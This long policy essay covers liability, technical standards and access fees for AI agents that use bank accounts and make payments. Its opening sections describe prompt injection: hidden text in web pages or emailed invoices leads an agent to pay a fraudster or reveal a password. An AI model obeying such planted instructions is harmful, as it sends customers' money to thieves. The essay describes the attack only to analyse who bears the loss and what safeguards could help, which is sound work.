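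### How hidden text misleads an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is reading as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. A web page might contain a sentence in white letters on a white background telling agents to send payment to a new account. A person wouldn't see the sentence, but an agent would read it and may treat it as part of its task.

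*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use different bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner hasn't clicked on anything suspicious or approved the payment.

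Britain has two ways to get such money back, and neither clearly applies. The business could say the payment was unauthorised, but its bank could reply that the owner authorised the agent to settle invoices. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is narrower than permission to choose recipients. The other route is a scheme that, since October 2024, has required payment companies to reimburse many victims of authorised payment fraud. It covers people whom a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades into paying, but in this case the fraudster deceived only the agent.

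American law is no clearer. A transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the customer's access device through fraud. In a prompt injection attack, though, the thief may never see the customer's password or token, because he tricks the agent that already holds it into paying him.

The closest comparison in the CFPB guidance is probably a criminal who hacks into a customer's phone and uses her mobile wallet to take money. Those transfers are unauthorised, even though the wallet company had her card details with her permission. If planting hidden text counts as taking control of her agent, she should get her money back. But if it is more like lying to a friend running an errand for her, she bears the loss from the friend's mistake. The first comparison seems better when the hidden text replaces her instruction altogether, and the second when the agent merely relies on a false claim about a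 shop.

### The same thief, three different results

Small changes to the attack can change who pays. Suppose the thief wants $1,000 from the same customer and has a choice of hidden instructions:

- **"Send me the password."** The agent reveals it, and the thief logs in and takes the money. This is probably an unauthorised transfer.
- **"Pay this account."** The agent sends the money, and the answer is unclear.
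- **"This shop is genuine."** The agent recommends a fake shop, and the customer approves the payment herself. She has authorised it, so Regulation E's limits on her losses don't help.

The thief, the victim and the amount are the same in all three cases. The customer's behaviour hardly differs between the first two, and in the third she was arguably more careful, because she checked the payment before it went through. A rule meant to encourage customers to supervise their agents would not deny them a refund for supervising carefully.

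The distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments worked reasonably well when either the customer or a thief made the payment. It works less well when a customer gives an AI agent general permission to pay and the agent makes a bad decision. Banks also need evidence of what the customer delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a November conference held by The Clearing House, an American payments company, examined how banks could verify this.

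European law already contains a more flexible test. Under Article 76, a customer who authorised a payment started by the payee can get her money back if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the payee took more than she could reasonably have expected. Her earlier spending and the circumstances help determine what was reasonable, and she may have to prove her case. A car hire company that takes €1,000 when she reasonably expected €200 might have to return the money, even though she gave it permission to charge her card.

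That article concerns only the amount and doesn't cover payments that the customer's own agent starts. Lawmakers could write a similar test for agents, based on whether the payee, the amount and the purpose were within what the customer could reasonably have expected from her instruction. The repair bill and the payment to the thief would fail that test, while a slightly expensive pair of shoes would pass. People would still argue over borderline cases, but they would be arguing about the issue that matters to the customer.

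### Banks put the loss on customers

The large American banks have acted without waiting for a new test. Bank of America cited uncertainty about liability as a reason for its October restrictions on agents, and in November several banks began to settle who is liable in their own contract terms.

Citi changed its online agreement to make customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post that relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Customers are also responsible for what hackers do if a tool leaks their login or is hacked. PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October. The banks say they won't reverse transactions made by automated assistants, even mistaken ones.

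These terms may not change much for an agent's own mistakes, because Regulation E already makes a customer liable when someone she gave access exceeds their authority. Citi's treatment of hacking is much harder to defend, because it seems to conflict directly with the CFPB's guidance on logins that criminals steal from third parties, and a bank can't use its terms to remove a right that federal law gives the customer. She gave the hacker no authority over her account, though Citi could reply that she gave the tool real authority. It would also be odd if sharing her login with a lender left her better protected than sharing it with an assistant.

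The banks do have good reason to worry. A duty to refund every mistake would make them insurers of software they didn't choose and can't inspect. Customers might also take less care if somebody else covered the losses.

However, Citi has exempted its own AI agents from the added liability. This might be reasonable, since Citi can test and control them. But the exemption also gives customers a reason to use Citi's agent even when an outside agent is better at finding a higher interest rate elsewhere. A fairer rule would also exempt any outside agent that met the same safety conditions.

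By early December, regulators were looking at whether banks' policies were unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A court might well uphold a bank's terms when an agent pays the wrong bill but reject them when someone hacks a login.

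### Purchases by card

When an agent shops with a card, the shop may bear the loss. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report from the nonprofit FinRegLab, describes how card networks assigned the risk of disputed payments as of September 2025. If a customer used a physical card in a shop and the shop obtained a valid authorisation, the bank that issued the card bore the risk. For online purchases, the shop's bank bore the risk and passed it on to the shop by contract.

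An agent never presents a physical card, so its purchases count as online ones. Suppose a shop makes $50 on a $1,000 television. If the customer successfully disputes the purchase and the television can't be recovered, the shop loses the $950 it paid for the stock and has to sell another 19 to make up for it. This gives shops a strong reason to block agents, even if most agents buy what their users want. Shops also can't always tell whether an agent or a person placed an order.

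Credit cards offer American customers some protection that bank transfers don't, such as limits on liability when goods don't arrive as agreed. But this protection generally doesn't cover transactions by someone the customer authorised to use her card. If she gives her card to a friend who buys the wrong television, she has to ask the friend for the money. By the same logic, if her AI agent bought the wrong television, she would have to ask the agent's maker for the money.

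Some of the people FinRegLab interviewed want to change the American rules so that shops don't bear the losses. Companies that provide shopping agents would have to tell customers that they have weaker rights to dispute purchases an agent makes. Shops would have one less reason to block agents, but a warning does little for a customer who can't judge how often her agent makes mistakes. The agent's maker knows more about those mistakes and can do more to prevent them, so it makes more sense for the maker to take over the shop's share of the loss.

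Agents may also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. They suit automated payments because they move quickly and avoid card fees. But it is unclear whether the American law behind Regulation E covers them, so a customer could lose the protection she has with a bank transfer because her agent chose a cheaper way to pay.

### What an agent's maker should owe

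Many people FinRegLab interviewed would treat a mistake by an outside agent like a mistake by a human helper. The bank and the shop would owe nothing, and the customer and the agent's maker would decide between themselves who bears the loss. They would treat attacks by outsiders separately.

The comparison with a human helper is reasonable for the bank, but it fails for the agent's maker unless the maker accepts the responsibility a human helper would have. Someone who spends a friend's money on the wrong thing may have to pay it back, whereas software makers often use licence agreements to disclaim liability, as Quick and colleagues point out. Product liability law for AI is still developing, and it is unclear how an AI developer and a company that builds a financial assistant on its model would share the blame. If the bank can rely on the comparison while the maker disclaims liability,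 the customer bears the loss by default.

A duty of loyalty would help with only some of these losses. If an agent steers the customer to an insurance policy that costs $1,000 more than an equally good one because the agent's maker earns a commission, refund rules would not help her, since she authorised the payment. A duty of loyalty would let her recover the difference.

But an agent that pays the previous tenant's repair bill or acts on hidden text hasn't been disloyal to anyone. Those cases call for a duty of care, which would make the maker liable if it released an agent without reasonable protection against common errors and attacks. "Reasonable" is hard to define while prompt injection has no complete solution, but a court could still ask practical questions, such as whether the agent checked with the customer before paying a new recipient.

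The customer would also have trouble proving her claim, because she would have to show what went wrong inside software she can't examine, possibly to recover a few hundred dollars. PSD2's burden of proof could be adapted so that the agent's maker would have to produce records of the customer's instruction, the material the agent read and the payment it made, or else bear the loss. This would be demanding for small developers, but it would give them a strong reason to keep the records needed to decide fairly who made the mistake.

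### Could the bank still refund first?

Europe's rules on who pays first should work well for an agent whose operator is licensed and insured. The bank refunds the customer, the operator tries to show that the agent followed the customer's instruction, and the insurer pays if the operator can't show this. Regulators would mainly need to decide when an agent's bad decision counts as the operator's fault.

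Insurers would also have to consider that many agents can fail at once. One careless employee at a payment firm usually affects a limited number of customers, but hidden text on a popular website might mislead 10,000 copies of the same agent in an afternoon. If each copy lost €1,000, the total would be €10 million, or 200 times the minimum initial capital of a firm that only initiates payments. The minimum insurance for an agent operator should reflect this risk as well as the total value of its payments.

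A contract could serve much the same purpose as a licence when the company is known but unlicensed. An American bank that gives an AI company access through an API can require the company to hold insurance and compensate the bank for the agent's mistakes. Large AI companies could presumably afford this. The arrangement fails when the agent logs in with a customer's password, because the bank then has no contract with the company. The bank could refund the customer and sue the company, but few banks would do that for $1,000.

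A company that can't find insurance might instead pay into a shared fund. If one agent payment in 10,000 led to a $1,000 loss, a charge of ten cents per payment, or 0.2% of an average $50 payment, would cover the losses before administrative costs. The real loss rate could be far higher or lower, since there are no public figures on how often agents make payments that their users didn't want. The fund would need to limit what each agent could spend until there was better evidence about losses. It would also have to charge companies more if their agents were error-prone, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones.

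Requiring banks to refund first would also give American banks another reason to refuse outside agents, which they are allowed to do, unlike European banks dealing with licensed firms. The duty would work better if agents whose operators can pay also had a right of access.

Software that the customer runs herself is the hardest case, because the bank has nobody to recover the money from. If an open-source agent on her laptop pays a stranger, refunding her would spread the loss across all the bank's customers, including those who don't use agents.

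It would also invite fraud. She could write the hidden text herself, let her agent send $1,000 to a friend, and then ask the bank for a refund. She controls the agent and its records, so the bank would find it very difficult to prove what she had done. The same trick is possible with a company's agent, but the company has records that she can't easily alter.

A workable compromise is to divide the loss at a limit that the bank enforces. Suppose a customer registers her own agent with the bank and lets it spend up to $300 a month. She would bear losses from the agent's mistakes up to $300, including those caused by prompt injection. The bank would bear anything above that, because it should have refused the payment. If the agent tried to send a stranger $1,000, the bank would reject the payment and she would lose nothing, but she would bear the full loss if a prompt injection made the agent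 send $300.

When she sets the limit, the bank should tell her plainly that she could lose that amount. She should still have her ordinary protection if a thief steals the agent's token and uses it from his own computer. Some people will still find $300 too much to risk on software whose mistakes nobody has agreed to pay for. They could set a lower limit, or use an agent whose maker has agreed to pay.

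## Who writes and tests the standards?

Britain required its nine largest banks to fund a body that wrote a single open banking standard. The EU set legal requirements and left the technical specifications to industry groups, which wrote several. In North America, most connections now follow the standard from FDX, a voluntary association of banks, aggregators and apps. AI companies, card networks and identity organisations are now writing standards for AI agents, but most of these cover shopping and payments, not access to accounts.

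### What two systems have to agree on

Suppose a budgeting app connects to two banks, and the customer has £500 and a pending £80 card payment at each. Under the label "balance", one bank sends 500 and the other sends 420 because it subtracts pending payments. Both answers are reasonable, but an app that treats them alike will misread one. A standard prevents this by specifying the data format, including what each field means.

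The app and the banks also need a security profile, which sets out how the app proves its identity and how they all protect the tokens. Without rules for consent screens, one bank may ask the customer for one tap and the other for six. Shared error messages show the app why a request failed. The banks need a shared definition of performance too, because a bank that leaves planned maintenance out of its figures will look more reliable than one that counts it.

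Vague definitions in an API matter more when an AI agent uses it. A developer who isn't sure what "balance" means can ask the bank once and write the answer into the code. An agent may have to guess, and it might guess differently next week. This is a reason to adopt the clearer API descriptions that companies proposed to FDX.

### Three ways to write a standard

Britain's standard covers data formats and security as well as APIs. It came into use in January 2018, the year after the competition authority's order, though several of the nine banks needed extra time. A developer who had connected an app to one of the nine could reuse most of the work for the other eight.

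The EU chose not to impose a common API standard because it worried about hindering innovation and competition between standards, according to Colangelo and Khandelwal. The best-known specification to result came from the Berlin Group, a coalition of European banks and payment organisations, which published its first version in early 2018. French and Polish banks had their own specifications. The Berlin Group also left banks enough choice that two could follow its specification and still require third parties to write different code for each. A bank could send the customer to its own login page, ask her to approve the request in its app, or have the third party pass on her login details.

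Competition between standards works best when the people who suffer from a bad one can choose another. In Europe, each bank chose its standard and apps had to support it. When the European Commission later consulted on sharing more kinds of financial data, respondents said the lack of standardisation was a major obstacle. The Commission's FIDA proposal would have made companies develop common standards together, but *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Europe is now abandoning that plan.

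FDX began in 2018 as a subsidiary of a nonprofit that financial companies use to share information about cyber threats. Its members propose changes to the standard, and it normally publishes updates twice a year. Anyone who passes basic identity and sanctions checks and accepts the licence can use the standard for free. FDX's *Application to the CFPB* reported 94 million connected accounts in September 2024. By April 2026 there were 114 million, an increase of roughly a million a month.

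| | Britain | EU | FDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The nine banks, for the standard and their own interfaces | Each bank for its interface, and apps for supporting several specifications | Members through fees, and each bank for its interface |
| How long it took | About a year from the order to the launch | Nearly four years from the directive to the date its technical rules applied | Six years from its founding to 94 million accounts |
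| How uniform the result was | One specification for the nine banks | Several specifications, with options inside them | One specification, in successive versions that banks adopt voluntarily |

The times measure different things, so they don't show that Britain was six times as fast as FDX. Britain also had only nine banks to coordinate, while the United States has thousands. The costs are even harder to compare, because most of the money goes on each bank's own systems. No member provides more than 2% of FDX's funding, so it must come from at least 50 sources.

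Colangelo and Khandelwal judge the British approach more effective than the European one. They identify a real problem in Europe, but some of their evidence for Britain's success comes from the British authorities, which have an interest in praising their own scheme. Colangelo and Khandelwal recommend a centrally set standard whether a country's main aim is competition, consumer control, security or financial inclusion, but they recommend compulsory data sharing only when the aim is competition or consumer control. In India, a subsidiary of the central bank already writes the API standard, and companies decide whether to join.

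A central standard can still be expensive. Australia also imposed one, and an independent review found that complying with its scheme had cost far more than originally estimated. A regulator that sets a standard for agents should therefore start with a small one.

### How FAPI hardens OAuth

OAuth leaves developers many choices, some of which are too risky for a bank. FAPI, originally short for "Financial-grade API", is a stricter version from the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that writes standards for logging in and sharing access. Britain built its open banking security on an early version. With the current one, FAPI 2.0, connecting an app works roughly like this:

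1. The app sends the details of its request directly to the bank, which returns a reference. In ordinary OAuth these details can travel through the customer's browser, where malicious software might alter them.
2. The app also creates a one-time secret and sends the bank a scrambled version of it.
3. The customer approves the request at the bank, and her browser carries a short-lived code back to the app.
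4. The app exchanges the code for an access token. It has to show the original secret and prove its identity with a private key, so a thief who has intercepted the code can't use it.
5. The bank links the token to a key that the app holds. An ordinary token works like cash, because anyone who has it can spend it. A FAPI token is useless without the key.

These measures stop outsiders from stealing or altering messages, but they don't stop prompt injection, because the misled agent holds the right key. According to FDX, as of March 2026 FAPI did not yet cover the ways customers delegate to agents.

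A related standard, Rich Authorization Requests, would be more useful for limiting what an agent can do. It lets an app request permission for one kind of payment on one account instead of a broad scope such as "transactions". Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance* reports that several open finance schemes already use it, including the United Arab Emirates' scheme. The technical format for much finer permissions therefore exists, but North American banks lack an agreed list of the permissions they will offer.

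### Testing whether a bank complies

A bank can claim to follow a standard and still get the details wrong. A conformance test checks the claim by sending the bank's interface a prepared set of requests. One request for transactions might carry an expired token, another a token for a different account, and a third a date in the wrong format. The bank should refuse each request and return the correct error message. In Britain, Open Banking Limited supplies software for testing the API, and the OpenID Foundation runs separate tests for FAPI.

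FDX planned a voluntary programme in which banks could certify that their interfaces followed its data format. Such a programme is useful, but the banks with the worst interfaces have the least reason to volunteer. A developer would learn which banks had passed, but not whether the others had failed or never tried.

A technical test also can't catch the tedious consent screens that the EBA objected to. Britain dealt with these by including guidelines for customer screens in its standard.

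Testing matters at least as much for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once broad objectives turn into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. The article is about safety standards for powerful AI models, but the argument also applies to agents, because nobody can test a promise that an agent will "act responsibly" with a bank account until someone defines what that means.

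### Standards for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI agents to connect to outside tools. Anthropic developed it, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, now oversees it. Suppose an aggregator offers a "get transactions" tool through MCP. When a customer's assistant first tries to use the tool, the aggregator's server directs it to where it can obtain permission. The customer logs in and approves, and the assistant receives a token through OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the protocol that banks use.

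That token works only with the aggregator's server. The server must not pass it to the bank and needs separate authorisation there, so one leaked token doesn't give access to every service in the chain. But MCP covers only the connection, so it doesn't define what a transaction record contains, or whether the assistant should receive 90 days of records or five years.

Most of the other new protocols are for shopping and payments. The table draws on FDX's survey of them.

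| Protocol | Main companies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Payments that an agent makes for a customer |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases that an agent makes for a customer |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Proof of an agent's identity when it shops |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Payment credentials made for agents |
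| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google | Signed proof that a purchase follows from the customer's instruction |

Some of these can be used together. A shop could use Visa's protocol to recognise an agent and Verifiable Intent to check what the customer had asked for. Others overlap, so a shop that wants customers from both Google's and OpenAI's assistants may have to support two ways of selling. This resembles the European problem, except that the shop now does the extra work.

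Identity organisations are working on how an agent proves who authorised it. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 about agents inside businesses, where one employer usually controls both the agent and the files it reads. When a customer's agent reads her bank records, no single party controls both. The OpenID Foundation's group on identity for AI agents published South's paper on delegation. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, calls for open standards that would let companies verify that a person authorised an agent's purchase and what limits that person set.

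In its March survey, FDX found no other body writing technical standards for agents that read customers' financial data through APIs. It had set up its own task force on the subject in late 2025.

### Agreement on problems, not solutions

FDX asked the industry for input in April 2026 and received 30 written submissions totalling more than 500 pages. FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance* reports that companies broadly agreed about the problems but disagreed about the solutions. FDX sorted the problems into seven areas. The second and third columns of the table are a judgement about each area, not FDX's findings.

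| Problem area | What a standard could fix now | What it could not fix yet |
|---|---|---|
| Consent when an agent's purpose changes | A record of the stated purpose and an end date | Whether a request really serves that purpose |
| Human approval and proof of consent | A signed record of what the customer approved | When an agent should stop and ask |
| Risks between companies | A common log format and a way to report incidents | How well an agent resists prompt injection |
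| Storage, withdrawal and model training | A withdrawal notice that every company must confirm | How to remove data from a trained model |
| API access or scraping | Published tests of what the API can do | Whether agents' makers will prefer it |
| Reading or acting | The format and limits of a payment request | Which decisions to leave to an agent |
| Agent identity | The name of the operator | Whether its agent is any good |

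Companies also proposed ten kinds of solution, including a framework for "responsible agent operators" and labels that would show where data goes after it leaves the app. The most concrete idea is an "agent-safe" profile of the FDX standard, which would restrict agents to a chosen set of functions, permissions and behaviours. For example, the profile might let an agent read balances and prepare a payment, but not change the customer's address or close her account.

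In July FDX promised a synthesis paper within weeks and planned to begin formal standards work in October. The respondents' main advice was to adopt other bodies' work where it is mature and write only the parts specific to financial data. But FDX has ruled out setting minimum quality criteria for agents or saying who is liable for their mistakes, so its planned work would not settle either question for banks.

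### What is ready to standardise?

A rule is ready to standardise if two banks would give the same answer to the same request. When an agent asks to make a payment under a mandate with fixed limits, any bank can check the signature, the payee and the amount. Any bank can also check the agent's identity and whether a token has expired.

Logs are ready for a standard too, and I think they deserve more attention than they get. If the bank's log shows a rejected payment at 14:59 and the AI company's log shows a successful one at 15:01, somebody has to work out whether they are the same payment. A shared reference number sent with every request would settle it. FDX could define one without resolving any of the harder disagreements about agents.

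Purpose fails the test. If the customer asks for help with her insurance, one bank might consider her mortgage payments relevant because the mortgage requires buildings insurance, but another might not. A standard can give the stated purpose its own field, which would help in a dispute, but the bank can't tell from that field whether the agent needs the data. Ankit Agarwal of Skyfire, which sells payment tools for agents, said at FDX's July webinar that broad mandates based on a customer's intent can be "dubious". Over a long conversation, the customer and the company receiving the request may come to understand it differently.

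An agent's judgement is even harder to certify. A bank's interface should treat identical requests identically, so passing a test is good evidence about the next million requests. An agent may respond differently to the same request each time. If it handled 1,000 test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 mistakes in a million payments. The rate could be higher if real payments differ from the test payments or if someone tries to mislead the agent.

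These tests are still worth running, and a bank might reasonably give an agent with better results a higher spending limit. Writing a pass mark into a standard would be premature, because an operator can change the model next month.

FDX points out that a language model may be unpredictable when it chooses what to do, but the API request it sends is as definite as any other. Banks can therefore standardise and test the requests now, without waiting for the model to become predictable.

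Nate Soffio of Prove, an identity company, suggested at the webinar that standards should cover whatever crosses a boundary between parties that need to trust each other, such as credentials and signatures. He would leave the rest to competition, including the design of what customers see. This is a good rule for most things, but I disagree about the bank's consent screen, because a customer connecting an agent to her existing account can't choose a competitor's screen.

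### Is a voluntary body enough?

FDX has done well at replacing passwords for reading data, a change many banks wanted anyway. It is less likely to succeed alone with payments by agents, because those payments threaten banks' idle deposits and the agents compete with the banks' own. Not every bank gains from delay, since password logins also cause them trouble, but enough banks might gain to hold up a standard.

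The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) anticipated part of this problem. Its director at the time, Rohit Chopra, warned standard-setters against practices that favour dominant firms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. In January 2025 the bureau recognised FDX as a standard-setter for five years. The CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires equal representation on FDX's board for data providers, such as banks, and for third parties. The full board has 12 seats for each group and two for non-commercial members such as consumer groups. A new standard needs two-thirds of the votes at the meeting.

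If all 26 directors attend, a standard needs 18 votes, so any nine directors can block it. Neither banks nor apps can impose a standard on the other. However, a failed vote leaves existing arrangements in place, which for payments by agents means the bank's own website and, increasingly, the bank's own agent. An equal power to block therefore favours the side that is content to wait. The rules would allow banks to use their seats to block standards for this reason, though FDX's directors vote individually and there is no evidence that banks have done so.

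Recognition doesn't solve this. FDX sought recognition only for data formats, because it considered its guidance on security and consent screens unsuitable as a test of legal compliance. The bureau also did not make recognition depend on the content of any particular standard. A court has since stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule behind the recognition, so American banks can ignore the result without breaking that rule.

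Canada has tried combining public authority with a voluntary body. Its Consumer-Driven Banking Act became law in March 2026 and puts the Bank of Canada in charge of the scheme, according to the Canada Gazette's *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026). On 20 November the government chose FDX to set the technical standard. A separate Canada Council, in which only Canadian residents and businesses can vote, will make decisions independently of FDX's main board, according to BetaKit's *Canada to appoint US-based Financial Data Exchange to set technical standards* (2026).

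The government took eight years to get from announcing open banking to choosing FDX. *Ottawa chooses the U.S.-based Financial Data Exchange* (Brownell, 2026) reports that worries about FDX's American origins took up the last months. By then the government had little choice. Brian Harris, who runs a credit union in British Columbia, argued in *An obscure data standard is the latest open banking holdup* (Brownell, 2026) that any Canadian standard would have to be compatible with FDX's, and his advice was to "copy and paste what the standard is".

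Britain could end up in a similar position with agents. The next phase of the Smart Data Accelerator will examine the "trust infrastructure" that agents need to operate safely with shared data, according to the FCA's *Mortgages and open finance policy sprint*. GoCardless, which sells bank payments, says in its *AI Adoption Plan* that the regulator's Mills Review favours developing standards for trusted agents within the existing open finance framework. But under its *Open finance roadmap*, the FCA will wait until 2027 to identify where companies need common frameworks or shared infrastructure, and until 2028 to 2030 to help launch schemes on a larger scale. By then, protocols from Google, OpenAI and the card networks may be as hard to replace in Britain as FDX was in Canada.

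It would be better if an industry body wrote the standard and a regulator set the deadline, along with a default that would apply if the body missed it. For payments by agents, the default could be the limits British banks already enforce on variable recurring payments, plus a signed mandate and a shared log reference. If nine directors blocked a proposal, the default would then take effect instead of another year passing without a standard. The regulator would also need the power to make banks adopt the result, and someone other than the banks should run the tests.

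Airlines and shops mostly have no regulator that could do this. They will probably adopt whichever protocol brings them the most customers, so the largest AI companies may end up setting the rules. Open protocols would still help smaller developers if those developers can use the protocols without a competitor's permission and have a say in how the protocols change.

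## Who pays for access, and who gains from it?

Banks in the EU and Britain must give licensed apps free basic access to payment accounts. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase introduced fees for account data in 2025, and the aggregators that send almost all outside requests for that data have since agreed to pay. Who pays matters more with AI agents, because they may send many more requests than a budgeting app and may move the idle deposits that banks profit from.

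A bank that must open its interface for free pays for the interface and helps its competitors. If it spends $1 million making the interface more reliable, its customers' budgeting apps work better, but so do the tools of a rival lender that wants those customers. The bank saves money by building only what the law requires, which helps explain Europe's poor interfaces. A fee gives the bank a reason to keep the interface running well, but a bank that can set any fee can also charge more than competitors can afford.

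### Free access and paid extras

| | What banks must provide free | What they may charge for |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Reading payment accounts and starting payments | Services beyond what PSD2 requires |
| Britain | The same, plus mandates for moving money between a customer's own accounts (nine largest banks) | Other mandates, such as paying a supplier |
| US, 2024 rule (paused) | Data on deposit and credit card accounts | Services outside the rule |
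| US, in practice | Nothing | Whatever the two sides agree |
| US, reported proposal | A set number of data requests | Requests beyond that number |

PSD2 keeps access free partly by barring banks from requiring a contract, which they could use to demand payment. Britain's version is a more useful model for agents because banks provide a minimum for free and charge for the rest. A bank that earns a fee on each electricity bill paid this way has some reason to make payment mandates work well. Free mandates may benefit from the same engineering, although the bank might improve only the paid service.

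### JPMorgan's bill

In 2025 the CFPB stopped defending its 2024 rule, which would have banned fees for data access. That July JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging them. Plaid's bill was reportedly $300 million, or 75% of its 2024 revenue, according to McKenzie's *Open Banking and payments competition*. A trade group said JPMorgan's data alone would cost the companies that had received notices between 60% and well over 100% of their annual revenue.

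After financial technology and cryptocurrency companies complained, some through people close to the White House, the CFPB asked the court for time to rewrite the rule. At first the aggregators refused to negotiate. One of their trade groups was preparing a lawsuit when Plaid settled in mid-September, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025). In their joint announcement, JPMorganChase and Plaid disclosed only that the renewed agreement "includes a pricing structure" and would not affect what Plaid's current customers pay.

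The final price was probably much lower than the opening demand. FinTech Weekly reports that one aggregator, apparently Plaid, sent 1.08 billion requests in June 2025 (*JPMorgan to Charge Fintech Aggregators for Data Access Amid Rising API Volume*). That is about 13 billion a year, so the opening demand of $300 million would have been about 2.3 cents per request. People familiar with the deal told American Banker that the fees were fractions of a cent per data pull (*JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*). If a pull is the same as a request, Plaid would pay less than $130 million a year at that volume.

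By November JPMorgan had signed contracts for paid access covering more than 95% of data requests. "The free market worked," its spokesman said, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025). Both sides did bargain, and the price fell. But McKenzie estimates that about 44 million Americans have checking accounts at Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, and few apps can do without all of those customers. An aggregator could refuse a small bank's price much more easily.

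### Do fees reduce waste?

Banks argue, with some reason, that companies overuse data access when it is free. JPMorgan received 1.89 billion outside requests in June 2025, and customers initiated only 13% of them (Advisor Perspectives, *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position*, 2025). Kate Prochaska, a managing director at the bank, told a panel that some aggregators had collected as much as 50% more data than their apps needed. She said companies start to ask "do I need to ping this often?" once they have to pay (Payments Dive).

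The 13% figure makes the waste look larger than it is, though. A budgeting app's overnight update counts as a request that no customer initiated, even though the customer signed up for it. According to Prochaska's other figures, monthly requests rose from one billion to two billion between 2023 and 2025, while the number of apps rose from 5,000 to 11,000. Requests per app fell slightly, from about 200,000 to 180,000. Most of the extra requests seem to have come from the growth in apps, which open banking was supposed to produce.

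PNC, another large bank, told the CFPB that free and unlimited access gives companies little incentive to limit how often they request data, how much they take or how long they keep it. A fee per request would discourage only frequent requests, and it could lead companies to take more data and keep it longer. If the maker of an AI assistant has to pay the bank every time a customer asks a question, the maker will want to fetch five years of transactions once and store them, which leaves more to delete when the customer withdraws permission.

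Banks also want payment for risk. According to FinTech Weekly, JPMorgan found that transfers involving aggregators were 69% more likely to lead to fraud claims, and attributed $50 million of losses that year to them. But if every request had the same fee, an app that updates a budget 30 times a month would pay 30 times as much as one that fetches an account number once to collect a payment, even though the second creates more fraud risk. JPMorgan's fees reportedly differ by use, which might correct for this, but outsiders can't check because the terms are secret.

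### The payment business behind the data

McKenzie, who advises Stripe, argues that the dispute is mostly about payments. An app can use open banking to read a customer's account number and balance, then collect money from her account through ACH, the network for direct transfers between American banks. The network's own fee is about a fiftieth of a cent. On a $100 purchase, a large bank earns about 26 cents if she pays by debit card, and a bank typically earns more than $2 if she pays by credit card.

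On this view, banks that charge for data protect their card income by making a cheaper way to pay more expensive. Visa took the threat seriously enough to offer $5.3 billion for Plaid in 2020, but antitrust authorities opposed the purchase. McKenzie also rejects the complaint that checking accounts barely make money, because banks use them to win customers for credit cards and mortgages. Answering data requests may still cost banks money, but his argument is a good reason not to let a bank set the price alone.

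The Financial Technology Association, which represents companies that use bank customers' data, says existing law prohibits banks from charging fees for access, according to Banking Dive. Section 1033 doesn't mention fees. The association argues that a right to one's own data means little if the bank can charge whoever helps to collect it.

A fee limited to the cost of answering requests would be a fair compromise if somebody could verify that cost. At two billion requests a month, each tenth of a cent charged per request brings in $24 million a year, so small accounting choices would matter a lot. For example, a bank could count its whole cybersecurity budget as part of the cost of sharing data.

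### A free allowance

In November 2025 the CFPB was expected to limit banks' fees to recovering their costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025). By June 2026 the plan was to let banks charge only after answering a certain number of requests for free, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026). The CFPB had still not published the proposal in August, so the number of free requests remained unknown.

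Suppose a bank must answer 60 free requests a month for each customer and may charge half a cent for each additional request. A budgeting app that updates daily makes 30 requests and pays nothing. An assistant that checks a customer's account every hour makes 720 and pays $3.30. An assistant with a $20 subscription can absorb that charge, but a free one can't, especially if the customer has accounts at three banks.

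Who gets the free requests matters a great deal. If each company that connects directly to the bank received a million, a new app with 10,000 customers could update all their data daily at no cost. But most new apps connect through an aggregator, which would use up its million within an hour. An allowance for each customer of each app would reach the small companies it is presumably meant to help.

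Other lawmakers have proposed different answers. A New York bill would ban fees and cover more kinds of accounts than the federal rule, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although federal banking law may override it. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would stop banks from refusing screen scrapers unless the customer had opted out. This would limit API prices, because an aggregator facing a high fee could go back to using passwords. It would also preserve screen scraping, which others have spent a decade trying to phase out.

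### $1.6 trillion that earns no interest

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to Albu, Apollo's chief economist calculated that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* suggests that assistants such as Muse could soon move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%.

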